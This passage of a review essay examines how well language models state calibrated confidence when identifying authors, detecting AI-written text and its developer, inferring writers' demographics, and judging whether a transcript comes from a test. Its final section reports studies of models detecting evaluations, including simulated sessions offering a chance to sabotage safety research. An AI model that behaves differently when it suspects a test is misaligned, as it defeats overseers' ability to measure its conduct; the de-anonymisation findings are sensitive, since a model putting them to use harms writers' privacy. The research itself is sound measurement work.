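| Below 25% | 75% | about 7% |
| All answers | 100% | 27% |

The confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones well. It is above 25% for about 81% of the right answers but only about 4% of the wrong ones. Even checking only whether it is above 25% would give an AUROC of about 0.88.

Calibration is worse, at least above the line. Answers there were right 87% of the time, but their average confidence was at most 68%. Since the overall average was 17%, it could reach 68% above the line only if every answer below the line had a confidence of zero.

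One answer above the line was about a signed review for the journal *Nature Sustainability*. The model noticed that the reviewer claimed to be mainly a wellbeing researcher, made a specialist point about economic growth and happiness, and used British spelling. It named the right person with 27% confidence. Its confidence was 93% for a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, whose style is much better known.

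Confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones partly because some wrong answers are easy to anticipate. Pangram labelled about a quarter of the public texts as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 rarely named the right person for these. A model could appear to separate right from wrong answers fairly well just by lowering its confidence on machine-written prose. The combined figures also mix sets with accuracies from 21% to 46%, so a confidence of 30% need not mean the same thing for a story as for a Reddit comment.

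Confident mistakes were rare for the Claude models. Wrong names with a confidence of 80% or more made up 0.3% of all answers from Fable 5.2 and 0.4% from Opus 5.5. The figure was 3.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Those percentages are shares of all answers, which makes DeepSeek's record look better than it is. Its average confidence was 43%, but only 5% of its answers were right. Even if all of those right answers had a confidence of 80% or more, they would only about equal the number of wrong answers in that range, so at most about half of the answers in that range were right.

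Desai and colleagues also drew calibration curves, one set for the public texts and another for the 398 private reviews. They conclude that the confidence stated by the Claude models is too low and that DeepSeek's is too high. Turning a stated confidence into a realistic probability therefore requires a different correction for each model.

### How well does the model know the person?

The experimenters could predict a model's success with a given writer without showing it any of that person's writing. They gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. They asked in two separate conversations and averaged the ratings.

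On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it could identify from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.89. Using the number of times an account had posted in the same forum over the previous year gave an AUROC of 0.78. Even among accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified 17% to 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others.

The ICML reviews gave a similar result. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for none of the reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76% of those by people it rated 3. The model's success correlated only weakly with a reviewer's number of papers (0.13) or citations (0.11). It correlated more strongly (0.31) with how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in a large public collection of training text.

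The familiarity rating can show a writer how exposed they are. Getting one requires a name to ask about, and the rating is not a probability that the person wrote a text. It would probably be less useful for checking a model's guess, because a model that guesses wrongly may well pick someone else it knows.

Familiarity is not enough either. In a test with 565 Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5 rated 385 as familiar but had identified only 166 of those from real comments. The experimenters then gave it only the username and forum for each account, had it write two comments in that account's style, and asked it to name the author of each imitation.

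| Accounts | Number | Target named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Not familiar, but identified | 31 | 16% |
| Neither | 149 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 could produce a recognisable imitation mainly of people whose real writing it could also recognise. That is what one would expect if the model relied in both tasks on the same beliefs about which words a given person is likely to write. But the same model wrote and judged the imitations, so another judge might not see the resemblance.

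Exposure also matters when there is no text to judge. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three older models the titles and publication years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The models' error, counting both invented and missing authors, was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. A separate multiple-choice test led Zhong and colleagues to conclude that the failures on little-known papers came mostly from trouble retrieving the names rather than a lack of knowledge.

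If the same is true of unsigned texts, a model may fail to name Brandt when it isn't given a list of candidates, but still pick Brandt from a list. Low confidence could then mean that the model failed to recall a name, even though the text contained enough evidence to identify its author.

### Thinking longer and asking again

The effect of reasoning effort supports this explanation. Desai and colleagues gave three models 442 Reddit comments from 216 accounts and varied how long the models could reason. For accounts that Fable 5.2 knew only a little, accuracy rose from 8% to 38% with more effort, mostly between high effort (18%) and maximum. This group had only 19 accounts. Accuracy stayed close to 90% at every level for very familiar accounts, and was zero for unfamiliar ones until maximum effort, when it reached 8%.

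The comments contained the same evidence at every reasoning level, so the extra accuracy must come from what the model recalls or how it combines the clues. A model's confidence therefore applies to a particular amount of reasoning as well as a particular text. A confidence of 10% may be realistic after brief reasoning but too low for the answer the same model would give after reasoning for longer.

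Repeating the question reveals more about uncertainty. Across the five runs, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for 32.6% of the Reddit comments and the right name every time for 25%. A name that never changed was therefore right about 77% of the time (25 ÷ 32.6), compared with about 8% for a single run when the name changed.

Familiarity also had a large effect here. The model was right in all five runs for 93% of comments from the most familiar users and 0.4% of comments from completely unfamiliar users.

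Agreement between runs is another measure of a model's confidence, and it doesn't depend on the model stating a number. It also gives a rough distribution over names: if a model answers "Brandt" in 80 runs out of 100 and "Ames" in 20, its behaviour implies 80% confidence in Brandt. Comparing that share with the stated confidence for each text would test whether the stated confidence matches the model's behaviour. The test would be imperfect, because each run includes new reasoning, and the name might change because the model happened to notice a different clue.

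### Human or machine, and which company's machine?

The test of whether models can tell human from AI writing covered 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. For each document, the models judged separately who had come up with the ideas and who had written the prose. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon were right about the prose 94–95% of the time and about the ideas 89–90% of the time. False accusations were very rare. Carbon attributed the prose to AI in only one of 9,687 English documents written by people.

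However, the number in these answers is an estimate of how much of the ideas or prose came from AI, not a confidence. The prompt asks for this share on a scale from 0 to 1, and the experimenters counted 0.5 or more as a verdict of AI. A model that is certain that a person wrote half an essay and a chatbot wrote the other half should answer 0.5, but a model that has no idea who wrote the essay could give the same answer.

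Naming the company behind an AI text was harder. The experimenters had 34 models from 11 companies write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Five models then tried to name the developer, model family and exact version behind each text, without a list to choose from. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 60% of the texts. It was right for 99.8% of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35% of those from the other eight companies. Opus 5.5 was right for 50% of all the texts, 98% of those from the same three companies and 20% of the rest.

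Each answer had three parts but only one confidence. The next table shows why that is a problem, using the 973 texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The confidences were published as ranges, so the averages in the table are minimums. The figures for exact versions are maximums calculated from the published totals.

| Model giving the answer | Average confidence | Right company | Right exact version |
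|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | at least 40% | 99.8% | at most 16% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 38% | 98% | at most 15% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at least 88% | 98% | at most 19% |

Fable 5.2's confidence is far too low as a probability that it named the right company, but far too high as a probability that it named the exact version, which is closer to what the prompt requested. The confidence can be scored only after someone decides which claim it refers to. The same problem could arise with human authors if a model names a married couple who write together or gives a pen name.

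The exact versions were hard to identify because most of the models were new. Fable 5.2 named the right version for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, all released before mid-2025, but for only one of the 1,792 texts from the 24 models released in 2026. For those, it usually named an older model from the same company, since it could have learned little or nothing about the newest ones in training.

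### What the wrong answers suggest about priors

Familiarity with a writer could help a model in two ways. The model may assign a higher prior to someone whose writing makes up much of the training data, before it considers the text's style. It also has a better idea of how that person writes, which makes the likelihood more informative. Either would raise accuracy for familiar writers, but a strong prior should also lead the model to credit them with unfamiliar writers' work.

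The company test shows this kind of mistake. Anthropic's models wrote 299 of the texts, but Fable 5.2 named Anthropic 587 times and was right 51% of the time. OpenAI's models wrote 300, and Fable 5.2 named OpenAI 776 times and was right 39% of the time. It named one of the eight less familiar companies 694 times and was right 79% of the time. A reader with a strong prior would behave this way, because such a reader needs more evidence to name an unlikely candidate. Weaker models relied on familiar names even more. GPT-6.1 Sol answered "OpenAI" for 1,808 of the 2,542 texts.

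Some of these mistakes seem to come from the likelihood rather than the prior. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed nearly all texts from Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of texts from an earlier release, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. US agencies report that Moonshot trained K3 on output from a Claude model, a practice called distillation, which could have made K3 write like Claude. A separate statistical comparison of word frequencies and punctuation also placed K3 closest to Claude.

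When the detectors attributed other texts from open models to Claude, their explanations usually mentioned few of Claude's distinctive habits. Desai and colleagues interpret these cases as a detector defaulting to a familiar company.

Such a prior can be reasonable and still produce poor results in a test. Suppose a text's style fits Claude and Kimi equally well, but Claude produces ten times as much of the text in circulation. Bayes' rule then gives Claude a probability of 91%. In a test with equal numbers of texts from each, Claude would be the right answer only half the time. The 34 models in the company test each wrote about 75 texts, whatever their popularity, so a prior based on how much people use each model lowers scores on that test. Similarly, with human authors, confidence that is calibrated for one collection of texts may not be calibrated for another where famous writers are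 rarer.

Subject matter alone can narrow the list of likely authors. Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers that Pangram labelled as human-written and gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords about a paper or its title and abstract. They asked for two researchers who work on the problem, one senior and one early in their career, and told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper. One of the two names was an author for 12% of papers when the model saw keywords and 53% when it saw the title and abstract. When given the full text and the usual question about authorship, the model named an author for 76%.

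### Five candidates and an abstract

Knowing who works on what probably also matters in the closed-list experiment from *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, which used more than 12,000 papers published in 2024 and 2025. In most tests, the five candidates were the paper's last-named author and four other researchers who worked on similar topics. The models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3-70B, are much weaker than those Desai and colleagues tested.

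When all the candidates worked in the same area, Qwen ranked the true author first for 42% of papers, compared with 20% expected from guessing. When the other candidates were drawn at random from all fields, that rose to 69%. So matching a topic to a person accounts for much of Qwen's success.

The experimenters built "suspect sets" by going down the ranking and adding names until their combined confidence scores reached a chosen threshold. With scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, a threshold of 50% gives a set of two names. At that threshold, Qwen's sets contained 1.95 names on average and included the true author 62% of the time. Randomly chosen sets of that size would include the author 39% of the time.

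For comparison, twenty graduate researchers did the same task with five papers each. They ranked the true author first in 11% of cases, well below what guessing would give, and did worse than chance at every rank. The paper's conclusion that the model was almost four times as good as the researchers is based on this below-chance score.

| True author ranked | Researchers | Guessing | Qwen2.5-72B |
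|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11% | 20% | 42% |
| In the top two | 23% | 40% | 62% |
| In the top three | 41% | 60% | 76% |
| In the top four | 61% | 80% | 88% |

The researchers put the true author last in 39% of cases, while guessing would do so in about 20%. If the 100 judgements were independent, guessing would produce a result that bad about once in 100,000 tries, so lack of knowledge cannot explain it. The true authors may have been less well known than their rivals, which led the researchers to choose the wrong names systematically. Alternatively, many candidates may have tied on a score of zero, and the scoring may have placed the true author behind the others. Whatever the reason, the researchers are not a sound baseline. It is fairer to compare Qwen with guessing, and Qwen did about twice as well.

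The paper also gives conflicting figures for expected calibration error. In one place it reports 0.30 for Qwen. In another it reports about 0.06 for the models with the same type of rivals, and about 0.08 with similar researchers from a different database. The 0.30 figure is hard to reconcile with the sizes of the suspect sets, which imply that Qwen usually gave its first choice a score between 0.4 and 0.5. That choice was right 42% of the time, so the error for first choices should be small.

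### Scores that hardly change

The sizes of the suspect sets point to a more serious problem. The first three rows of this table show the average number of names in a set at each threshold. The last row shows the set sizes that would result if a model gave every paper the scores 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
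| Llama 3, similar researchers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 2.00 | 2.84 | 3.84 |
| Qwen, similar researchers | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 2.97 | 3.92 |
| Qwen, random rivals | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 2.10 | 2.84 | 3.79 |
| Same five scores every time | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Two fixed patterns can closely reproduce Llama 3's row. If the model used the pattern above for 83% of papers, and scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 for the other 17%, every average would be within 0.01 of the published one. Many other combinations could give the same averages, so this does not prove that the model used fixed patterns.

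The published AUROC values allow another check. They pool the candidates for all the papers, so they should rise if a model gives its first choice a higher score when the evidence is strong. A model that ranked the candidates exactly as Qwen did, but gave the same five scores for every paper, would have an AUROC of 0.67, and Qwen's published value is about the same. For Llama 3, fixed scores would give 0.66, and the published value is about 0.68. The rankings contain information about who wrote a paper, but the scores add almost nothing to them.

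The paper claims that harder lists produce larger suspect sets, but its main evidence is almost certainly a misprint. That evidence is an average of 2.78 names for Llama 3 at the 50% threshold, with rivals from the second database. The paper's table gives 1.78 at 50%, 2.78 at 60% and 2.00 at 70%. A suspect set cannot shrink when the threshold rises, so the 2.78 should almost certainly be 1.78. With that correction, Llama 3's sets were slightly smaller for that harder list than for the easier one.

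Fixed scores can still look well calibrated if the task happens to have the right difficulty. The next table compares the fixed score at each rank with how often the candidate at that rank was the true author.

| Rank given by Qwen | Fixed score | True author, similar researchers | True author, random rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 42% | 69% |
| Second | 30% | 19% | 16% |
| Third | 15% | 15% | 7% |
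| Fourth | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| Fifth | 5% | 12% | 4% |

When the list contains similar researchers, the fixed scores are off by an average of about 4 percentage points across the five ranks. This is close to the paper's lower figures for calibration error, so fixed scores could have produced those figures if the experimenters averaged over all five candidates. When the other candidates are chosen at random, the first choice still gets a score of 40%, which is 29 points too low.

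## Are the odds any good for a writer's age, sex or background?

Most people have written too little in public for a model to identify them by name. But a model can still guess what sort of person wrote a text, for instance a married man in his forties who lives in Melbourne. Researchers call this attribute inference, or author profiling. Models are often good at it, but it is much less clear whether they can give accurate probabilities for their guesses, because researchers have mostly collected the guesses alone.

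### Reddit comments and ranked guesses

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test, in *Beyond Memorization*. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked nine models to guess up to eight facts about each user. For each fact, they asked the models to give some reasoning and then three guesses, best first. GPT-4 was the strongest model they tested. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time.

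| Attribute | Labels scored | GPT-4's first guess right |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Current location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age (within five years) | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 40 | 62.5% |

Some clues are very specific. In one example, a commenter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, where these turns are common.

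The study's certainty ratings, from 1 to 5, came from two of the researchers, not from the models. The Reddit users had not supplied their details, so the two read the comments, worked out what they could, and rated each label for certainty and difficulty. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web. The researchers scored the models only on labels with a certainty of 3 or more, which left 1,066 of 1,184.

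When both researchers labelled the same attribute and were at least "quite certain", they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, and GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of those 222. The researchers' difficulty ratings also predicted GPT-4's mistakes, though unevenly. On five of the attributes, it was right for 85% of the easiest labels, 84% of the second-hardest and 69% of the hardest. The second-hardest labels often depended on looking up a fact, such as where people sell a certain drink.

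These accuracy figures are an imperfect guide to what a model's odds should be, because an answer is marked correct if it agrees with a human reader of the same comments. If the reader and the model both wrongly assume that someone who writes about make-up is a woman, the model's answer still counts as correct. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,900 Twitter users from a 2018 competition that supplied the users' actual gender. It was right 90.2% of the time, well below the 97.8% it scored on the comments, although tweets may simply contain fewer clues.

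The test's other weakness is that it leaves out the hard cases. The 520 users and eight attributes make 4,160 facts to guess, and the researchers were certain enough to score only about a quarter of them. A model that learned from this test to give 86% odds would probably be far too confident about the other three quarters, where the comments gave human readers little evidence.

A ranked list of guesses is also a poor substitute for odds, because it doesn't show which first guesses are more likely to be right. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) still uses an adapted version of the same prompt, with three guesses and no probabilities.

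*GraphProfiler* (2026) includes a prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 and lets it answer "Unknown". A 4 can't be read as a probability until someone measures how often answers rated 4 are correct. *Polarization by Default* (2026) had two small models guess the demographics of Twitter users and kept a label only if both models gave it. The models agreed about 79% of the time. Requiring agreement filters out some random errors, but not errors that both models make for the same reason.

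### What models assume when a text says little

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions that reveal nothing about who is asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They told the models to work out the asker's gender, race, social status and education, and whether the asker lived in a city or the countryside. They counted any definite answer as a mistake.

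GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Most guesses were that the writer was male, White, urban, well off and well educated. A model's size didn't predict how often it declined. When the prompt encouraged models to abstain, they stopped making most of these guesses, with education the main exception.

Single guesses cannot show how confident the models were that the typical asker was a well-off White man. If a model gives a 55% probability that someone asking about business loans is a man, its best guess is "male" every time. A model that puts the probability at 99% will give the same answers. Only a probability would distinguish the first model's mild and possibly accurate prior from the second model's serious bias. "55% male" would also be a good answer to a question that contains no clues, if 55% is the right base rate.

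Panda and colleagues checked whether the guesses were related to the models' other behavior. They compared three models' ordinary answers to the questions with the answers the same models gave when told that the asker was a man or a woman. The ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the gender that the model had guessed. This would be weak evidence that the guess reflects an assumption that already affects the model's answers. However, the reported distances are all around 0.9, which is surprisingly large for two answers to the same question. If those numbers are actually similarity scores, the ordinary answers were slightly closer to the version for the other gender.

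Defaults also appear when the text does contain clues. In *Probing Cultural Signals in Large Language Models through Author Profiling*, Lafargue, Guerra-Adames and colleagues (2026) asked small open models to infer a singer's gender and home region from lyrics in a collection of 10,808 songs. They had translated all the non-English lyrics into English. The best model got the gender right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and picked the right region out of six 44% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

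Four of the seven models defaulted to North America. They correctly placed most of the North American singers there, but also many others. The models were less likely to answer "North America" for lyrics in which they reported many cultural references (a correlation of −0.31). Lafargue and colleagues suggest that a model names another region only when there is a clear reason to. With one long prompt, Qwen never answered "Oceania" or "South America".

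As in the company test by Desai and colleagues, some of this could come from a reasonable prior that lowers accuracy only because the researchers balanced the groups. But never naming a region is harder to justify, since the lyrics of some South American songs must contain strong evidence of where they come from.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models estimate speakers' ages from recordings. About a third of Gemma's answers were exactly 25. Qwen was right for 77.5% of speakers aged 18 to 29 but only 3.3% of those over 50. A confidence of 43.8%, Qwen's overall accuracy, would be far too low for the younger group and far too high for the older one.

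### The wrong person from the right group

Demographic clues also affect guesses about individuals. Wyss and Overdorf (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, studied this with Reddit users who had declared their gender, birth year or native language. They used logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, rather than a language model. It chose among 4, 8 or 16 candidates based on features of their writing style.

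When the true author was on the list, the classifier made mistakes about equally often for each group. When the researchers removed the true author, so that every answer was wrong, the classifier tended to pick someone of the same gender as the real writer. It also tended to pick someone of the same generation, though not reliably with only four candidates. Native language had a similar effect, which was strongest for non-native speakers who shared a first language.

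Style carries some information about a writer's age, sex and background, so even a wrong name can be partly informative. If a model divides its probability among several candidates, the women's shares add up to its implied probability that a woman wrote the text. That total may be reasonable even if the real writer isn't on the list. But if the real writer is a woman who isn't listed, a listed woman is more likely than a listed man to be wrongly blamed for the text.

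### Three exam answers

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) looks directly at how confident models are about a writer's age. Three community college students had answered an extra-credit exam question about what happiness is and whether they were happy. A 17-year-old boy wrote, rather formally, that happiness means different things to different people, and that he was content but unsure if he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within and that she had a home, food and a car. A 45-year-old man wrote that he wanted season tickets for ice hockey.

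Lee gave all three answers to six models and asked them to match each answer to a label (17 and male, 28 and female, or 45 and male), with a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. The six versions of the task produced 1,081 sessions, 1,075 of them usable. The next table covers the version with no background information and a version in which the models estimated each writer's age without seeing any labels. Those estimates counted as right if they were within three years of 17 or gave a range that included 17.

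| Model | Average confidence | All matches right | 17-year-old matched correctly | 17-year-old's age estimated correctly, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 94% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | 76% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 63% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | 35% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 86% | 25% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | 23% | 10% | 0% |

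Random matching would be right a third of the time, so the bottom three models did no better than chance. But their choices were not random. GPT-4o got all three matches wrong in 24 of its 42 sessions, while random matching would do so in about 14. The weaker models usually attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because they treated formal, cautious prose as a sign of maturity.

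A little context changed some of the results. When Lee said that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Calling them answers to "a written survey" made no difference to Fable 5 but raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 25% to 46%, for no obvious reason. Lee also added a sentence saying that people may adapt their style to their audience, as students do for teachers. GPT-5.6 Sol then improved from 63% to 84%, and Fable 5 got every match right. The three weakest models didn't clearly change. The added sentence is close to a hint, since it suggests why a teenager might sound older. Nobody knows whether it would help with texts where the obvious guess is correct.

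In 15 sessions, 12 of them with the college label, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the answers at all. In some of these, it explained that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether their matches were right. Lee pooled the four versions of the matching task and found a weak positive correlation between confidence and correctness for Fable 5 (0.12) and almost none for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek. The correlation was negative for Gemini (−0.14), Grok (−0.21) and GPT-4o (−0.27), so these models were a little more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence differed much more between models than between a model's right and wrong answers.

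After most sessions, Lee revealed the true labels and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek was the least accurate model, but it used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. DeepSeek had no chance to learn from these explanations because each session started afresh, but they were not a sign of good judgement either.

### Asking for the whole distribution

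In another version of the task, the models gave a probability for each of the three labels on every answer. Fable 5's top choice was right 99% of the time, but the model gave the true label a probability of only 58.8%. DeepSeek's top choice was right 18% of the time, and the model gave the true label a probability of 25.0%.

Lee also reports the average entropy of these distributions, a measure of how spread out they are. With three options, the entropy is zero if one option gets all the probability and 1.58 bits if they share it equally. If the top option has probability m, the entropy is highest when the other two split the rest evenly:

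entropy ≤ −m log₂ m − (1 − m) log₂((1 − m) ÷ 2)

This sets an upper limit on m. DeepSeek's average entropy was 1.11 bits, so its top probability averaged at most about 73%. The table compares these limits with the confidence each model gave when it only had to make a match.

| Model | Confidence in a match | Average top probability in a distribution | Top choice right | Probability on the true label |
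|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | at most 62% | 99% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87% | at most 78% | 76% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | at most 67% | 62% | 47.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 73% | at most 65% | 27% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | at most 62% | 34% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88% | at most 73% | 18% | 25.0% |

Five of the six models gave their top choice a lower probability when they also had to give probabilities for the alternatives. GPT-4o's figure fell by at least 24 percentage points, with the same texts and labels. If GPT-4o has a settled belief about who wrote these answers, at least one of the two formats does not measure it accurately.

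The distributions from DeepSeek and Grok were also worse on these texts than an equal split across the labels. Both models gave the true label a probability of less than a third on average, which guarantees a worse Brier score and a worse log loss than the equal split.

### How much can three texts show?

Fable 5 was right 99% of the time but put 59% on the right answer. This doesn't show that it was underconfident, because those sessions all used the same three texts. Suppose that, for students who write answers like these, the most likely match is correct 60% of the time. A good judge would say 60% and choose that match in every session. The judge would be right 100% of the time if these particular students fit the pattern and 0% of the time if they didn't, and neither result would show that 60% was wrong.

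Repeating a question measures how consistent a model is. Calibration depends on how often the model is right across different writers, and three writers are too few to judge that. A probability of 59% on a correct answer may be quite reasonable for a few sentences of prose. DeepSeek's 25% on the true label is not in itself a mistake either, because a label given a 25% chance should turn out to be true about a quarter of the time.

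The choice of texts also matters, because Lee deliberately used answers that run against stereotype, with the most formal one by the youngest writer and the most casual one by the oldest. Suppose that the more formal of two texts comes from the older writer 80% of the time. A researcher who tests only the exceptions will find that a sound judge is 80% confident and always wrong. The stronger the misleading clue, the more confident the judge will be, so we would expect texts like these to produce a negative correlation between confidence and correctness. The correlation could even come from a single text, if a model was always surest about the hockey fan and usually wrong about him.

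The correlations are therefore weak evidence about how models behave in general. Desai and colleagues found that the confidence of Fable 5.2, a later version, distinguished right names from wrong ones well across thousands of texts by different people. Naming people is a different task, but this finding is a good reason not to conclude from Lee's results that stated confidence is meaningless.

The collapse in accuracy without labels may have another explanation. Lee argues that the multiple-choice format hides how poor the models' estimates are, but the labels also supply a prior by telling the model that one of the three writers is 17. Suppose a text is twice as likely to come from a teenager as from an adult. With one teenager and two adults on the list, the probability that the teenager wrote it is 50%. If teenagers write 5% of the texts a model might see, the same evidence raises the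 probability only to about 10%. A sensible judge could therefore pick the teenager from the list and still estimate an adult's age without it.

Even the effect of the college label might be partly reasonable. Lee suggests that Fable 5 treated a description of the setting as a claim about the people in it, but did not test this. Alternatively, the model may have treated prose like a school essay as weaker evidence of a young writer once it knew that all three texts were exam answers, since the exam would explain the style.

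The disagreement between models holds up despite these objections. From the same few sentences, Fable 5 usually chose one match with moderate confidence, and DeepSeek usually chose a different one with 88% confidence. Such high confidence is hard to justify from so little text, whoever the writers turned out to be.

Lee did not test human readers, so nobody knows whether people would do better. Other researchers cannot check the recorded ages against the signed exam papers, which have since gone missing. Lee is still seeking the writers' consent for this use of their answers, and will remove the text of anyone who refuses.

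### When is a demographic clue good evidence?

Under Bayes' rule, a clue should in principle shift the odds between two groups according to how much more often one produces it than the other. In another example from *Beyond Memorization*, a writer from Switzerland mentions having to do "RS" before university. RS is the army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so it is reasonable to infer that the writer is male, but not certain, because women can volunteer.

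For the cruise question, one model guessed that the asker was a woman, on the grounds that women like to plan their holidays in advance. Suppose women are in fact 1.2 times as likely as men to ask such a question. Starting from even odds, the probability that the asker is a woman should then rise to 55%. A model that treats the question as five times as likely to come from a woman will give 83%. Both estimates move in the right direction and would produce the answer "female" if only one word were allowed, but the second reflects a stereotype because it exaggerates how much the clue should change the odds.

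Counting the same evidence more than once has a similar effect. Formal vocabulary, long sentences and cautious phrasing tend to occur together as parts of one style. If that style is twice as common among older writers, it should raise the probability that the writer is older from 50% to 67%. A model that counts the three features separately, doubling the odds for each, gets odds of eight to one, or 89%.

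The odds can also be bad because the prior comes from the wrong population, even if the clue has the right weight. Models have learned a lot about populations. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census details such as job, income and marital status for 1,000 foreign-born people in New York, but none of their writing. GPT-4 predicted sex, income and place of birth almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 similar records. So some associations that look like prejudice are accurate for the population as a whole, but they may be quite wrong for a forum of retired engineers or a class that includes a 17-year-old.

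The *GraphProfiler* prompt tells the model not to guess from stereotypes, but allows indirect clues if they are "concrete and attributable to the user". This would rule out the cruise guess and allow the hook turn. The rule is less useful for a formal style, which is concrete enough but only weakly related to age.

Researchers can also test whether a model gives a clue too much weight by telling it to ignore the clue. If the model had been using the clue properly, its accuracy should fall. Lafargue and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations for wrong answers often cited a song's themes and emotions, so they told the models to disregard both when guessing the singer's region. Accuracy rose slightly, and for Llama, the gaps between regions in how often it recognised a singer's origin shrank by about a third.

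## Can a model give odds on a speaker's role or character?

Models can often guess better than chance whether a chatbot's user is an ordinary person or a researcher running a test, whether a line of dialogue belongs to a novel's hero or its villain, and whether they wrote a text themselves. But researchers have rarely asked them for probabilities. Most published figures come from labels the models chose, such as "test" or "me".

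### A real user or a test?

Developers test models before releasing them. If a model behaves differently when a conversation looks like a test, the results poorly predict how it will behave with real users.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC in that study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

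Those figures measure how well the models distinguish tests from real conversations, not how well calibrated their probabilities are. Researchers later gave five models the opening messages of these transcripts and asked for the probability, from 0 to 1, that each came from a test. Four of the five gave most of the real conversations a probability of 0.5 or higher. Only half the transcripts came from tests, so these estimates were probably too high.

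Li and colleagues tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. They also report a number called P(eval), which looks like a stated probability but is a count of votes. Each model answered up to five two-way questions about a transcript:

P(eval) = answers that meant "test" ÷ questions asked

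With five questions, P(eval) can take only six values. A middling value can also look like doubt when the model answered each question firmly. On a set of programming and office tasks, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether the likely motive was to get practical work done or to measure the model. It chose "measure" at most 5% of the time. When they asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark or from real use, it chose "benchmark" more than 89% of the time. Both answers can be right, because some benchmarks consist of practical work, but averaging them gives about 0.5.

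Models also disagreed about what counts as a sign of a test. One transcript contained a request for a spreadsheet and a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading as strong evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 answered that real workplaces review work too.

P(eval) even depended on which model had written the assistant's half of the conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, so any difference between the sessions' scores was an error. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the assistant least likely to be tests. But when the experimenters kept only the users' first messages and had each judge write its own reply, the judges rated the messages from Opus 4.5's users most likely to be tests. The judges had apparently relied on the assistant's style to answer a question about the user.

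A sufficiently realistic test can remove most of the clues that it is a test. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real sessions in which staff at the UK AI Security Institute had used a coding assistant, then simulated sessions with the same tasks, using a model to play the user and the computer. Shown one real and one simulated session, most models identified the simulation less than half the time, and the best did so 62% of the time. The models did better when the simulated task included a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often cited the high stakes. They gave a label and a short explanation, but no probability.

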